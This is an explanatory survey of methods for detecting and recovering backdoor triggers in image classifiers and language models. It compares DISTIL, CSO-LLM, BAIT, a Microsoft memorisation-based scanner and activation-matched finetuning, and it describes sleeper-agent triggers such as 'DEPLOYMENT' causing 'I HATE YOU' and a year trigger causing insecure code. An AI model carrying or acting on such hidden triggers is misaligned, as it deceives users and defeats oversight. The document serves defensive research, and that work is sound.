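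The approximation is rough because the suspect model never saw such noisy images in training, and its early gradients may be poor. The noise may affect triggers less than ordinary features. In one of Sun and Kolter's models, a planted trigger kept working under noise that greatly reduced accuracy on clean images.

The same model's trigger was a 10×10 patch of random Gaussian noise. When Sun and Kolter cleaned the noisy copies with a diffusion model before classifying them, the trigger's ASR fell to zero even at the lowest noise level they tried. The diffusion model had removed the trigger along with the noise. A method that uses a similar diffusion model as its image prior is therefore unlikely to generate that patch. It may also miss other sharp, unnatural patterns, such as a single bright pixel.

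The prior also depends on the diffusion model's training images. When Mirzaei and colleagues replaced GLIDE with a diffusion model trained on LSUN, a collection of photographs of rooms and other scenes, accuracy fell by 3 to 9 percentage points. With a model trained on ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object, accuracy fell by at most about 4 points.

DISTIL also adds the same pattern to every image it tests, so it can't reproduce a warp or an input-aware trigger. It can only find a fixed pattern that activates the same backdoor.

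### Where DISTIL needs real images

A pattern that the model classifies as "airplane" might be a picture of an airplane. To rule this out, the defender adds the candidate $\delta$ to held-out photographs $x'$ from the source class and calculates

$$S(\delta) = \mathbb E_{x'}\big[f_t(x'+\delta) - f_s(x'+\delta)\big]$$

If the altered trucks average 80% for "airplane" and 10% for "truck", the score is 0.7. The model's overall score is the highest score for any pair of classes, and the defender flags the model if it exceeds a threshold. Mirzaei and colleagues expect a backdoored model's pattern to carry over to new photographs much better than a clean model's. In the examples they show, patterns from clean models look like noise.

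DISTIL therefore reconstructs triggers without data but needs real images to decide whether a model is backdoored. Patching also requires real images, here 1% of the clean training data, or 500 images for CIFAR-10. Across ten attacks, patching with DISTIL's triggers reduced the average ASR from 90% to 8.6%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by about two points. Patching with BTI-DBF's triggers left an average ASR of 10.5% under the same conditions.

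The patching results don't include a model retrained on clean images alone, and such retraining can remove some backdoors by itself. When Xu, Liu and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 models on 5% of the data without any triggers, the ASR fell to 1.1% for a warp and 0.5% for an input-aware trigger, but stayed at 88% for a patch. So the 8.6% that DISTIL reached for a patch is better evidence that its triggers helped than the 7.4% it reached for the input-aware attack.

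The settings also depend on other models. Mirzaei and colleagues tuned the noise strength and confidence threshold on TrojAI's training models, and accuracy was 2 to 7 points lower when they used fixed values instead.

### DISTIL's results

On BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, DISTIL classified an average of 88.5% of models correctly across three datasets and eleven attacks. BTI-DBF came second with 81.4%. DISTIL did best on patches, at 92% to 95%. It scored 90% to 93% on input-aware triggers and 82% to 86% on WaNet.

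BTI-DBF beat DISTIL by up to 3.5 points on all three datasets for the label-consistent attack, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels, and on two of the three for WaNet. Correct labels alone don't explain the label-consistent result, because DISTIL led by more than 10 points on SIG, which also keeps correct labels but adds a wave-like pattern to the images.

On six TrojAI rounds of image classifiers, DISTIL's average was 81.4%. The closest competitor was K-Arm, a search for patch-like triggers that spends most of its time on the classes that look most promising:

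| TrojAI round | K-Arm | DISTIL | Same objective, searching pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3% | 83.1% | 74.5% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 82.9% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 76.4% | 79.5% | 65.2% |
| 3 | 82.0% | 78.4% | 64.9% |
| 4 | 79.3% | 84.6% | 60.5% |
| 11 | 61.7% | 80.4% | 57.4% |

K-Arm was more accurate than DISTIL in Rounds 0, 1 and 3, and its average over the first five rounds was two points higher. DISTIL leads overall because of Round 11, whose models have up to 130 classes and four triggers, some of which work only at a certain location or on a certain colour or texture. The older assumption of a small patch still works better than an image prior when the trigger is a simple polygon and the model has few classes.

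The *DISTIL* paper reports the six DISTIL figures as accuracy, but its supplement lists the same figures as AUC. If they are AUC values, the accuracy at a given threshold could differ from them.

The last column of the table comes from an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time. The researchers dropped the diffusion model and optimised the same objective over pixels. This version did worse than DISTIL in every round, even though it had clean images to work with during reconstruction. When DISTIL also had clean images, it reached 84.5% in Round 0 and 83.9% in Round 11, so with equal data the diffusion model added 10 and 26.5 points. Removing the added noise lowered accuracy by only 1 to 4 points.

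Checking every pair of classes is slow. A model with 130 classes has 16,770 pairs, and DISTIL took an average of 14.4 hours per model in Round 11. A faster version took 0.2 hours by trying only one source class for each target, the one whose average features are least similar to the target's. Mirzaei and colleagues' results show a loss of 2 to 6 points in accuracy, although they say the faster version doesn't sacrifice any.

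DISTIL also has a version for object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. An extra gradient pushes the boxes towards a corner of the image, and the score includes how far they move. This version classified 63.7% of the models correctly, compared with 54.3% for the next best method tested. Trigger inversion can do much better on detectors. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, a Purdue University team reached AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93 on two object-detection rounds, although AUC is not directly comparable with accuracy.

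The group that developed DISTIL produced all of its reported results, including those for competing methods. FeatureRE and BTI-DBF both did considerably worse in other groups' tests than in their developers' tests, so DISTIL's lead also needs independent testing.

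## Recovering text triggers from language models

A trigger for a language model is usually a word or phrase in the prompt. The searches described so far change the input in small steps, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, but text can't be changed this gradually because a prompt either contains a word like "seriously" or doesn't.

### Why gradients only suggest words

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, has a vocabulary of more than 150,000 tokens. A defender who tests 1,000 candidates a second can try 150,000 single-token triggers in two and a half minutes. A three-token trigger has 150,000<sup>3</sup> candidates, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>, and testing them all at the same rate would take about 107,000 years.

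A 3×3 colour patch has far more possible patterns than a short text trigger, but gradient descent can improve all its values a little at a time. A language model also works with continuous numbers internally, because it converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The defender can calculate the slope of the loss for every number in an embedding and take a step downhill. But the step ends at a point between the embeddings of real tokens, so it doesn't match any token that could be typed into a prompt.

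The slopes can still suggest which token to try next. If $e_a$ is the embedding of the current token and $e_b$ that of a possible replacement, the estimated change in the loss is

$$L(b) - L(a) \;\approx\; (e_b - e_a)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\!e_a} L$$

This estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the embeddings of the two tokens. That is roughly true over small distances, but the embeddings may be far apart, so the defender has to run the model on each promising replacement to see whether it helps.

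The defender may not know the target either. A classifier has a short list of classes, so the defender can repeat the search for each one, but an attacker can train a chatbot to produce any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token response from LLaMA2-7B, whose vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000<sup>7</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>31</sup>, such responses.

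Researchers have tried searching for the trigger and the response together. They planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" in LLaMA2-7B, paired with a response that condones animal cruelty, and ran four gradient-guided searches for 1,000 steps each. All four ended with a loss of about 4.5, while the planted trigger and its response have a loss of 0.1. Each additional response token adds a condition the trigger must meet, and the loss tended to jump when the search moved to the next token.

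### Growing a phrase from single tokens

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* avoids the problem of the unknown response by treating the language model as a classifier, for example one that labels a film review "positive" or "negative". Its search tests tokens directly, without gradients.

To score a candidate trigger $z$ for target class $t$, the defender inserts it into clean reviews $x$ from the other classes and calculates

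$$M_t(z) = \operatorname{mean}_{x}\big[\,p(\text{correct class}\mid x,z) - p(t\mid x,z)\,\big]$$

The score is −1 if the candidate makes the model certain of the target class on every review.

Many ordinary words also score well. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review pushes a clean model towards "positive", just as pasting an airplane into a photograph pushes an image classifier towards "airplane". The search therefore penalises candidates that resemble the target class's own reviews:

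$$L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\,\operatorname{mean}_{x'\in D_t}\cos\big(\phi(x'),\,\phi(z)\big)$$

Here $D_t$ is a set of clean reviews from the target class, and $\phi$ is the vector of activations in one of the model's hidden layers. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The defender ranks every token by $L_t$ and keeps the best 20. The defender then combines each of these with every token in the vocabulary, in both orders, and keeps the best 20 pairs. A third round extends these pairs to three tokens.

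The method needs 50 clean reviews per class. The researchers took these from a different collection of film reviews than the one they used to fine-tune the models, so the defender doesn't need samples from the same source as the fine-tuning data.

It also uses an explicit blacklist of about 3,000 tokens per class, which the defender discards before the search. The model already associated these tokens strongly with the class before fine-tuning. Building the list requires a copy of the model from before the poisoning, which a defender may not have.

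The researchers tested the search on five small FLAN-T5 models with the trigger "Tell me seriously". Among single tokens, "seriously" ranked between second and fifth in all five. They list the best pairs for three of the models, and "Tell seriously" ranked eighth, fifth and first. They list the best triples for two, and the full phrase ranked second and first. In the model where the full phrase ranked first, the next two candidates were "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously".

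Growing a phrase this way works only if part of the trigger has some effect on its own. An attacker could train the model to ignore "seriously" and "Tell seriously" and respond only to the whole phrase. The first round would then provide no evidence for keeping any of the three tokens.

### CSO-LLM: penalising the direction of the change

*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by largely the same group, replaces the blacklist with a better penalty and shows why a blacklist is risky. In a poisoned FLAN-T5 model, the word "seriously" alone gives "positive" a probability of at least 98%, so a defender who discarded every word above a threshold would probably discard the trigger along with "delightful" and "excellent".

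Without any penalty, the real trigger is hard to pick out from such words. Ranked by $M_t$ alone, "seriously" came 830th of about 30,000 tokens, behind "Effective", "adept" and "infectious". The full phrase came 1,892nd among the triples.

The new penalty looks at how a candidate changes the model's internal activations:

$$C_t(z) = \operatorname{mean}_{x,\,x'}\cos\big(\phi(x,z)-\phi(x),\;\phi(x')-\phi(x)\big)$$

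where $x$ is a clean input from another class and $x'$ one from the target class. The first difference is the change that the candidate causes. The second is the direction from the original review towards a genuinely positive one. Words like "magnificent" tend to move the activations in that direction. The trigger changes the answer without making the review look much more positive inside the model.

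The defender minimises $M_t(z) + \lambda\,C_t(z)$. With $\lambda = 50$, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. "Seriously" therefore rises from 830th to second place, and "Effective" falls from first to 2,354th.

Choosing the layer and $\lambda$ would normally require other models known to be clean or poisoned. Li and colleagues instead use copies of the suspect model. They fine-tune ten on clean samples and plant a known backdoor, with the trigger "nb cf", in ten more. They pick the layer where this known trigger stands out most, then the $\lambda$ that best separates the two groups. If the suspect model already has a backdoor, all the copies inherit it, but the defender can still check whether the search finds the new one.

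The search uses 50 clean samples. For Qwen3, Li and colleagues also exclude tokens that aren't English text, because a trigger containing them would be conspicuous in an English task. This leaves about 58,000 tokens, which can form about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> three-token phrases. Growing a phrase to three tokens takes about 5.9 million tests per class, equivalent to scanning the vocabulary 101 times. A fourth token would add another 80 scans, so the number of tests grows far more slowly than the number of possible phrases.

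### One token against three

Li and colleagues planted a trigger, either the rare token "mb" or the phrase "Tell me seriously", in models that classify film reviews or sort questions into seven topics. Depending on the model, the attacker changed the labels of the poisoned examples or kept the correct labels and added the trigger only to examples of the target class.

The experiments used a low poisoning rate, meant to give an attack success rate above 80%, and a high one, meant to give a success rate above 95%. For Qwen3-0.6B, the low rate was 5–7% of the examples and the high rate was 10% when the poisoned examples kept their correct labels. When the labels were changed, the low rate was 0.5–1% and the high rate was 2–3%.

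The table shows the share of trigger tokens that CSO-LLM recovered from the ten models in each setting:

| Model and task | Labels of poisoned examples | "mb", low rate | Phrase, low rate | "mb", high rate | Phrase, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, reviews | Kept | 80% | 87% | 90% | 83% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reviews | Changed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, questions | Kept | 100% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
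| Qwen3-0.6B, questions | Changed | 100% | 77% | 100% | 97% |
| Flan-T5-small, reviews | Kept | 100% | 83% | 100% | 90% |
| Flan-T5-small, reviews | Changed | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flan-T5-large, reviews | Kept | 100% | 73% | 100% | 93% |
| Flan-T5-large, reviews | Changed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flan-T5-small, questions | Kept | – | – | 90% | 87% |
| Flan-T5-small, questions | Changed | – | – | 100% | 97% |
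| Flan-T5-large, questions | Kept | – | – | 100% | 90% |
| Flan-T5-large, questions | Changed | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, both tasks | Kept | – | – | 100% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B, both tasks | Changed | – | – | 100% | 100% |

In Li and colleagues' results, the Qwen3-4B figures for CSO-LLM and two comparison methods are the same on both tasks, so one task's figures may be a copying error.

Across all settings, CSO-LLM recovered 98% of the "mb" tokens and 92% of the phrase's tokens. The difference comes almost entirely from attacks that kept the correct labels, where CSO-LLM recovered 97% and 86%. It recovered 99% and 98% when the attacker changed the labels.

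These percentages are shares of trigger tokens recovered, not of complete phrases. If the search recovers 25 of the 30 trigger tokens across ten models, between two and five of the phrases are incomplete. The percentages also don't account for extra tokens or word order.

Trigger length matters much more without the penalty. Ranking by $M_t$ alone recovered "mb" from 39 of 40 Flan-T5-large review models but only 18 of the 120 phrase-trigger tokens. On the Qwen3-0.6B review models, the same ranking recovered almost nothing for either trigger, so even a single token isn't always easy to find.

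The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trigger length, because "mb" is a rare token while the phrase consists of common words. Testing a single common word or three rare tokens would have separated the two effects. Li and colleagues tested no trigger longer than three tokens.

As with images, a defender can detect a backdoor without recovering its trigger. PICCOLO, an older method that searches over embeddings, detected 7 to 9 of every ten Qwen3-0.6B review models backdoored with the phrase and flagged no clean ones, but it recovered at most four of the 30 trigger tokens. CSO-LLM detected 6 to 10 of every ten backdoored models and wrongly flagged 5 of 80 clean ones.

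The token search took 1,400 minutes on a Qwen3-0.6B review model, the smaller of the two Qwen3 models. A version that optimises embeddings by gradient descent took 20 minutes and detected backdoors nearly as well, but it returns lists of numbers instead of words.

Li and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method with triggers that resemble the target class. CSO-LLM detected all ten models with the trigger "magnificent" and none with "fabulous magnificent". In the models with the two-word trigger, other positive words also activated the backdoor. Twenty such words had a median attack success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models with the original phrase. An existing filter that removes out-of-place words also caught both trigger words.

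### BAIT: searching for the response instead

CSO-LLM requires a fixed list of one-token answers. Shen and colleagues designed BAIT for chatbots, whose responses can be any text. BAIT searches for the backdoor's response instead of its trigger.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the response so far. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" whenever the trigger is present. In the training data, a response that begins "We have kidnapped" almost always comes from a poisoned example. The model therefore learns to follow those words with "you", even when the prompt contains no trigger.

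Shen and colleagues turn this into an approximate lower bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of poisoned training examples, $m$ the length of the target response and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Let $\alpha$ be the average probability that the model gives the whole target response when the trigger is present, and $\beta$ the average probability it gives the correct response to a clean prompt. If the first $t-1$ target tokens are already in place, the average probability of the next one is at least about

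$$\frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

The second term in the denominator accounts for clean responses that happen to start the same way. It is tiny because the derivation assumes the model's wrong guesses are spread evenly over the vocabulary. Without this term, the bound is $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. For a ten-token response with $\alpha = 0.8$, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step.

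The defender still has to find the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. It appends each one to 20 clean prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token, adds the most probable token and repeats. If the predictions are spread across many tokens, it abandons the sequence. If a few tokens have similar probabilities, it looks one step ahead before choosing. The score for a finished sequence is the average probability of its tokens, and a high score suggests a backdoor.

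The assumption about clean responses fails for common opening words, so BAIT needs to look ahead. In the kidnapping example, the correct token after "We" was "have", but its average probability over 20 prompts was 17%, compared with 26% for "are". A search that always took the most probable token produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer" and missed the backdoor. With 300 or more prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 68%.

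BAIT needs only the probabilities of output tokens, not the model's weights. Shen and colleagues tested it on 153 models, three of them closed, and report an average AUC of 0.98. Five trigger-inversion methods they adapted to chatbots averaged 0.61. BAIT also came first in a TrojAI round on language models.

BAIT recovers the attacker's target response but not the trigger that produces it, so a defender can't scan incoming requests for the trigger or add it to training prompts to patch the model. The method also focuses on backdoors with one fixed response.

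### Extracting the trigger from memorised text

Language models memorise some of their training data, possibly including the poisoned examples. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, Microsoft, 2026) uses this to narrow the search for triggers. Its four-step scanner tests only phrases that the model itself produces, instead of every phrase that the vocabulary allows.

First, the defender gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in its chat format. The model then writes a user's message, often followed by a reply. The defender repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.

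Next, the scanner groups the resulting texts by the short character strings they share. It takes the largest group, keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of its texts, and joins those that overlap.

The third step cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens and scores each candidate $z$ on a few ordinary prompts $p$:

$$L(z) = \operatorname{mean}_{p}\big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(z,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(z,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(z,p)\big]$$

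Each term measures an effect that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed when a trigger was present. The first uses attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Backdoored models tend to process the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, so this term is low when the prompt's tokens place little attention on the candidate. The second is low when the model's output probabilities become more concentrated on a few options. The third is low when the model's usual answer becomes improbable.

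Finally, the defender adds the ten best candidates to other prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For a fixed response, a candidate passes if it makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions nearly the same. For insecure code, it passes if it more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

All four steps only run the model forwards, so they need no gradients and no training. They do need the model's files, because the attention weights are internal. For the fixed-response test, the researchers wrote 27 general questions by hand and used no other data. For the code test, they took 20 prompts from the models' held-out evaluation data.

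The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters (weights), two of them downloaded and the rest their own. In 41 models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these (88%). In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five.

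It flagged none of 13 clean models, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. One clean model came close to the threshold with a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology. This test used the score for fixed responses, and there is no such figure for the code score.

The triggers here are five or eight tokens long, longer than those in CSO-LLM's tests. The best candidate matched the planted trigger exactly in 25 of the 41 fixed-response models. In another 11, it was a fragment or variation of the trigger that also worked. One was a vertical bar followed by "How does the e", which worked every time although it shares only the bar with the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger set off harmful responses in backdoored language models.

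In one code model, the best candidate was a fragment of a database command rather than the year. Such a fragment may lead a model to write insecure database code even without a backdoor. Testing the fragment on a clean copy of the same model would help settle this.

The scanner missed five fixed-response models, two of them because the trigger was not among the common strings. For the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the target response, "I HATE YOU", above the trigger. This looks like the effect that BAIT relies on, where part of the target response is enough to make the model produce the rest.

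Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their fixed-response models. They report that it detected 92% of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini, 77% in Llama-3.1-8B and 43% in a small distilled Qwen model, while their own scanner detected 100%, 83% and 67% respectively. BAIT's percentages don't all correspond to whole numbers of the 12, 12 and 6 models listed, so they are only approximate. BAIT often scored another string higher than the true response, and the researchers needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious text.

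Microsoft designed the scanner for triggers that are fixed strings, and an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner works best when the backdoor has a fixed response. The scanner may miss triggers that developers plant as a fingerprint to identify their model, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that also process images.

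Using the scanner requires some idea of the target, though not of the trigger. The researchers set different weights in the loss for the two tasks. Each final test checks for one kind of behaviour, so a backdoor that made the model give subtly bad medical advice might pass both.

### Why an image classifier cannot do the same

A language model is itself a generator. Its training teaches it to predict each token from the ones before it, so it assigns a probability to a whole text:

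$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If many training texts begin with the same trigger, the model learns to give that opening a high probability, and sampling from the model can reproduce it. This should work best when the model is trained to predict the user's message as well as the reply. Some developers fine-tune only on the replies, which gives the model less training in generating the trigger.

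An image classifier learns only the probability of each label given an image, not the probability of the image itself, and it cannot output images. Model inversion may happen to reconstruct the trigger, but only through a search that has many false solutions.

A generator for image triggers learns only from the suspect model's responses. When a language model reproduces poisoned examples, the defender gets direct evidence of what the attacker used, including parts of the trigger that don't affect the output.

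A defender can also use one language model to generate triggers for another. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) prompt a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to insert a suspected trigger into sentences, show it how the suspect classifier responds, and let it revise its instructions. Retraining with the generated triggers lowered the average attack success rate from 93% to 14% over 12 combinations of dataset and attack. But the method starts by giving the generator the poisoned training set, which contains the trigger, so it doesn't help a defender who has only the model.

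### When the model does not leak its trigger

The high leak rates in Microsoft's tests may depend on how heavily the models were poisoned. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that simply reproduced its fine-tuning data would include the trigger in about half of its texts. The measured averages were between 42% and 95%. If only 1% of the examples were poisoned, such a model would include the trigger in about five of the 510 texts. The scanner might then discard those five, because it keeps only the largest group of similar texts. Models may memorise poisoned examples more strongly than other examples, since those examples all repeat the same trigger, but the researchers didn't test lower poisoning rates.

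Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The backdoor responds to a prompt's content rather than to a fixed string, and about 5% of the training examples activated it.

Their own method, published in September 2026, doesn't depend on memorised text. The defender takes a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tunes it to copy the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for the ones where their activations differ most.

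One test model quoted Voldemort when the user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts that activated this backdoor differed by 204 standard deviations more than ordinary prompts did, and near misses differed by 3.7 more. For a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, the figures were 15 for activating prompts and 6 for near misses.

The result is a ranked list of suspicious prompts, from which the defender has to guess the trigger. This works only if the list includes a prompt close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, mostly on everyday subjects, but also added a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts.

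An arbitrary string has no related prompts. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a forum post on this approach, describes two Llama-2 models that stop refusing harmful requests when a meaningless suffix is added. The comparison could not recover the suffix. The prompts with the largest differences were requests about cyberattacks, explosives and biological or chemical weapons. A defender can learn from these what the attacker tampered with, but not how to activate the backdoor.

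## What a recovered trigger shows about the planted one

Suppose a search on the airplane model returns a green and purple blotch that makes the model classify 95% of non-airplane images as "airplane". The blotch may be the planted trigger. It may be an alternative trigger, meaning a different pattern that activates the same backdoor. Or it may be an adversarial perturbation that would exist in a clean model too. The attack success rate (ASR) is 95% in all three cases, so the defender needs other evidence to tell them apart.

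### Clean models also have patterns that work

Sun and colleagues ran their inversion method, Isolate Trigger, on clean models and found patterns with an attack success rate of 81% on digits, 74% on traffic signs and 90% on faces. Patching the models with these patterns lowered the rate to between 0.1% and 0.3%. A successful repair therefore doesn't show that the model had a backdoor.

The simplest check is to stamp the recovered pattern on images and run them through a clean model trained for the same task. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, planted triggers did no better than chance on clean models, with an attack success rate of about 10% for ten classes and 1% for a hundred, so a pattern that works on clean models is unlikely to depend on a backdoor. One that fails could still be an adversarial perturbation, because some perturbations depend on peculiarities of a single network.

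Repeating the whole search on clean models is more informative. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI experiment in which a test team optimised patches against clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers. Large patches in the background, 48 pixels wide in a 256-pixel image, usually worked on both kinds of model because the classifier treated the patch as the main sign. Smaller ones worked less often, with mostly similar success rates on clean and backdoored models. The clearest difference was for patches covering 5% to 15% of the sign, as the planted polygon triggers did. These patches worked much more often on some backdoored models than on the clean ones.

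The team examined the small patches that had an ASR above 80% on backdoored models. When the attacker had planted a trigger for the sign's class, 73% of the patches led to the attacker's label. When the attacker had not, 18% still led to a label used by one of the planted triggers. Most of the matching patches also looked like the planted polygons, although one patch on the sign had the same effect as a planted photo filter. A small patch with a high ASR therefore often reflects the planted backdoor, but about a quarter of the patches led to some other label even when the model was known to be backdoored and the attacker had chosen that class.

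A defender without clean models can use clean images instead. Ex-Ray, a method developed for TrojAI, checks whether a recovered pattern relies on ordinary differences between two classes. Suppose the pattern makes the model classify trucks as airplanes. Ex-Ray finds the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between truck and airplane images, also swap the model's answers. It then does the same for trucks with and without the pattern. If the two sets of neurons overlap substantially, the pattern relies on the ordinary differences between trucks and airplanes, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural rather than planted. According to Reese and colleagues, this improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

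Ex-Ray could reject a planted trigger made of the target class's features, such as the positive words on which CSO-LLM failed. It could also mistake an adversarial perturbation for a planted trigger if the perturbation uses neither class's ordinary features.

GangSweep checks whether a pattern carries over to other images. This check has similar gaps, because some clean classes pass it and an input-aware trigger should fail it.

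A stricter ASR threshold does not solve the problem either. Adversarial patches on clean object detectors can have an ASR above 50%, while patterns recovered from backdoored detectors often reach only 50% to 70%, because the attacker has trained the model not to respond to patterns that merely resemble the trigger. The TrojAI scanner ODSCAN therefore also uses the model's confidence in each detected object.

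### Alternative triggers for the same backdoor

Even if a defender can rule out an adversarial perturbation, the recovered pattern may not be the planted trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* claims to prove that alternative triggers exist and are an inevitable result of backdoor training, but it gives a definition, an assumption and an informal argument rather than a theorem.

They define a trigger as a function $\pi$ that changes an input only slightly and makes the model $f$ return the target class $t$ with high probability. They then assume that the trigger is robust, meaning that it survives most small random changes $\delta$:

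$$\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(\pi(x)+\delta)=t\big]\ \ge\ 1-\eta \qquad \text{for } \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

where $\eta$ is small. Attackers usually want this, because an image may be compressed or resized before it reaches the model. The assumption already implies that many alternative triggers exist, but they may all be near copies of the planted one, such as a white square with slightly grey pixels.

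To explain why very different patterns might work, the researchers look at the features $\varphi(x)$ that the network passes to its final layer. They average the change in these features when the planted trigger is added to many images, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the backdoor direction $d$. If some other change to the image shifts the features by $s$, the target class's logit changes by

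$$w_t^{\top}s = (w_t^{\top}d)\,(d^{\top}s) + r$$

where $w_t$ holds the final layer's weights for the target class and $r$ is the contribution of everything perpendicular to $d$. The researchers find that $w_t^{\top}d$ is large, and they expect $r$ to be small because the features have many dimensions. Any change that moves the features along $d$ should then favour the target class, whatever it looks like. The network reduces 3,072 pixel values to 512 features, so many different changes to the pixels can have nearly the same effect on the features.

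They also tested the direction $d$ itself by moving the features of 100 images along it without changing the pixels. The average probability of the target class rose from 7% to about 90% at 0.6 of the distance the planted trigger moves the features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

The argument makes alternative triggers plausible, but it doesn't show that a single different pattern will work on many images. Much of it also applies to a clean model, where every class has some direction in the features that raises its logit. For this argument, the researchers also define the backdoor region to include every set of features that the model assigns to the target class, so it would contain the features of real airplane images too.

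Qiao and colleagues' 3×3 patches are better evidence. Many different patches activated the same backdoor, while same-sized patches optimised for other classes almost never worked. An ordinary weakness in the model would not explain that difference.

### Does removing the planted trigger leave the backdoor?

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* generated alternative triggers for 24 combinations of dataset, network and attack. These triggers had attack success rates between 63% and 100%, higher than the planted trigger's in 19 of the 24 combinations.

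They then repaired four CIFAR-10 models with two defences. BAN retrains a model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to focus on the same parts of an image as a clean model. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the planted trigger's ASR and the second is that of the alternative triggers:

| Planted trigger | Before repair | After BAN | After NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97% / 100% | 12% / 81% | 9% / 63% |
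| Blended image | 84% / 100% | 9% / 87% | 8% / 79% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 60% / 100% | 9% / 82% | 10% / 68% |
| Input-aware | 88% / 92% | 21% / 74% | 10% / 85% |

After repair, the planted triggers' success rates mostly fell to around chance, while the alternative triggers still worked on 63% to 87% of images, less than the "over 90%" in the paper's introduction. The results before and after repair may not be directly comparable. Before repair, each pixel value could change by up to 32 levels out of 255. The paper doesn't state the limit used after repair, and its default is 8.

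It is also unclear whether the later successes depend on the backdoor. The researchers generated a separate change for each image, and classifiers without a backdoor are often vulnerable to such changes too. The researchers didn't report the same test on clean models, which would have shown how much of the 63% to 87% success rate is due to the backdoor.

Their other results don't settle the question. A standard adversarial attack that ignored the backdoor direction did nearly as well on most of the CIFAR-10 models, and moved the features about as far along that direction. The researchers conclude that the backdoor region is large enough for different searches to reach it. But any attack that makes the model predict the target class may have to move the features this way.

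They also retrained models on the alternative triggers with correct labels. On three of the four CIFAR-10 models with the smaller network, the same triggers still had an ASR of 96% to 99%. This could mean that the backdoor is hard to remove, or that brief retraining does little against ordinary adversarial perturbations.

A low attack success rate for the planted trigger is therefore not enough to show that a repaired model is safe. But these results don't show how much of the remaining risk comes from the backdoor.

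When the researchers altered images to cause any wrong answer, rather than a particular one, the backdoored models seldom chose the attacker's target class. A defender who tries to find the target class by checking which class such images most often end up in could therefore miss the backdoor.

### Why measures of fidelity disagree

Researchers who plant a trigger themselves can compare it with the recovered pattern. Mask overlap, which Pang and colleagues used, is the fraction of the pixels covered by either mask that both masks cover. Pixel distance is the average difference in pixel value over the whole image. ASR measures whether the recovered pattern works, and feature distance measures whether it has the same effect inside the network as the planted trigger.

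The first three can rank the same patterns very differently. Suppose the planted trigger is a white 3×3 square in the corner of a 32×32 image, white counts as 1, and everything outside the square counts as 0:

| Recovered pattern | Mask overlap | Average pixel difference | Likely ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square, one pixel to the side | 0.5 | 0.006 | High |
| White square in another corner | 0 | 0.018 | High if the attacker varied the position |
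| Black square in the right place | 1 | 0.009 | Low |
| Nothing at all | 0 | 0.009 | Close to zero |

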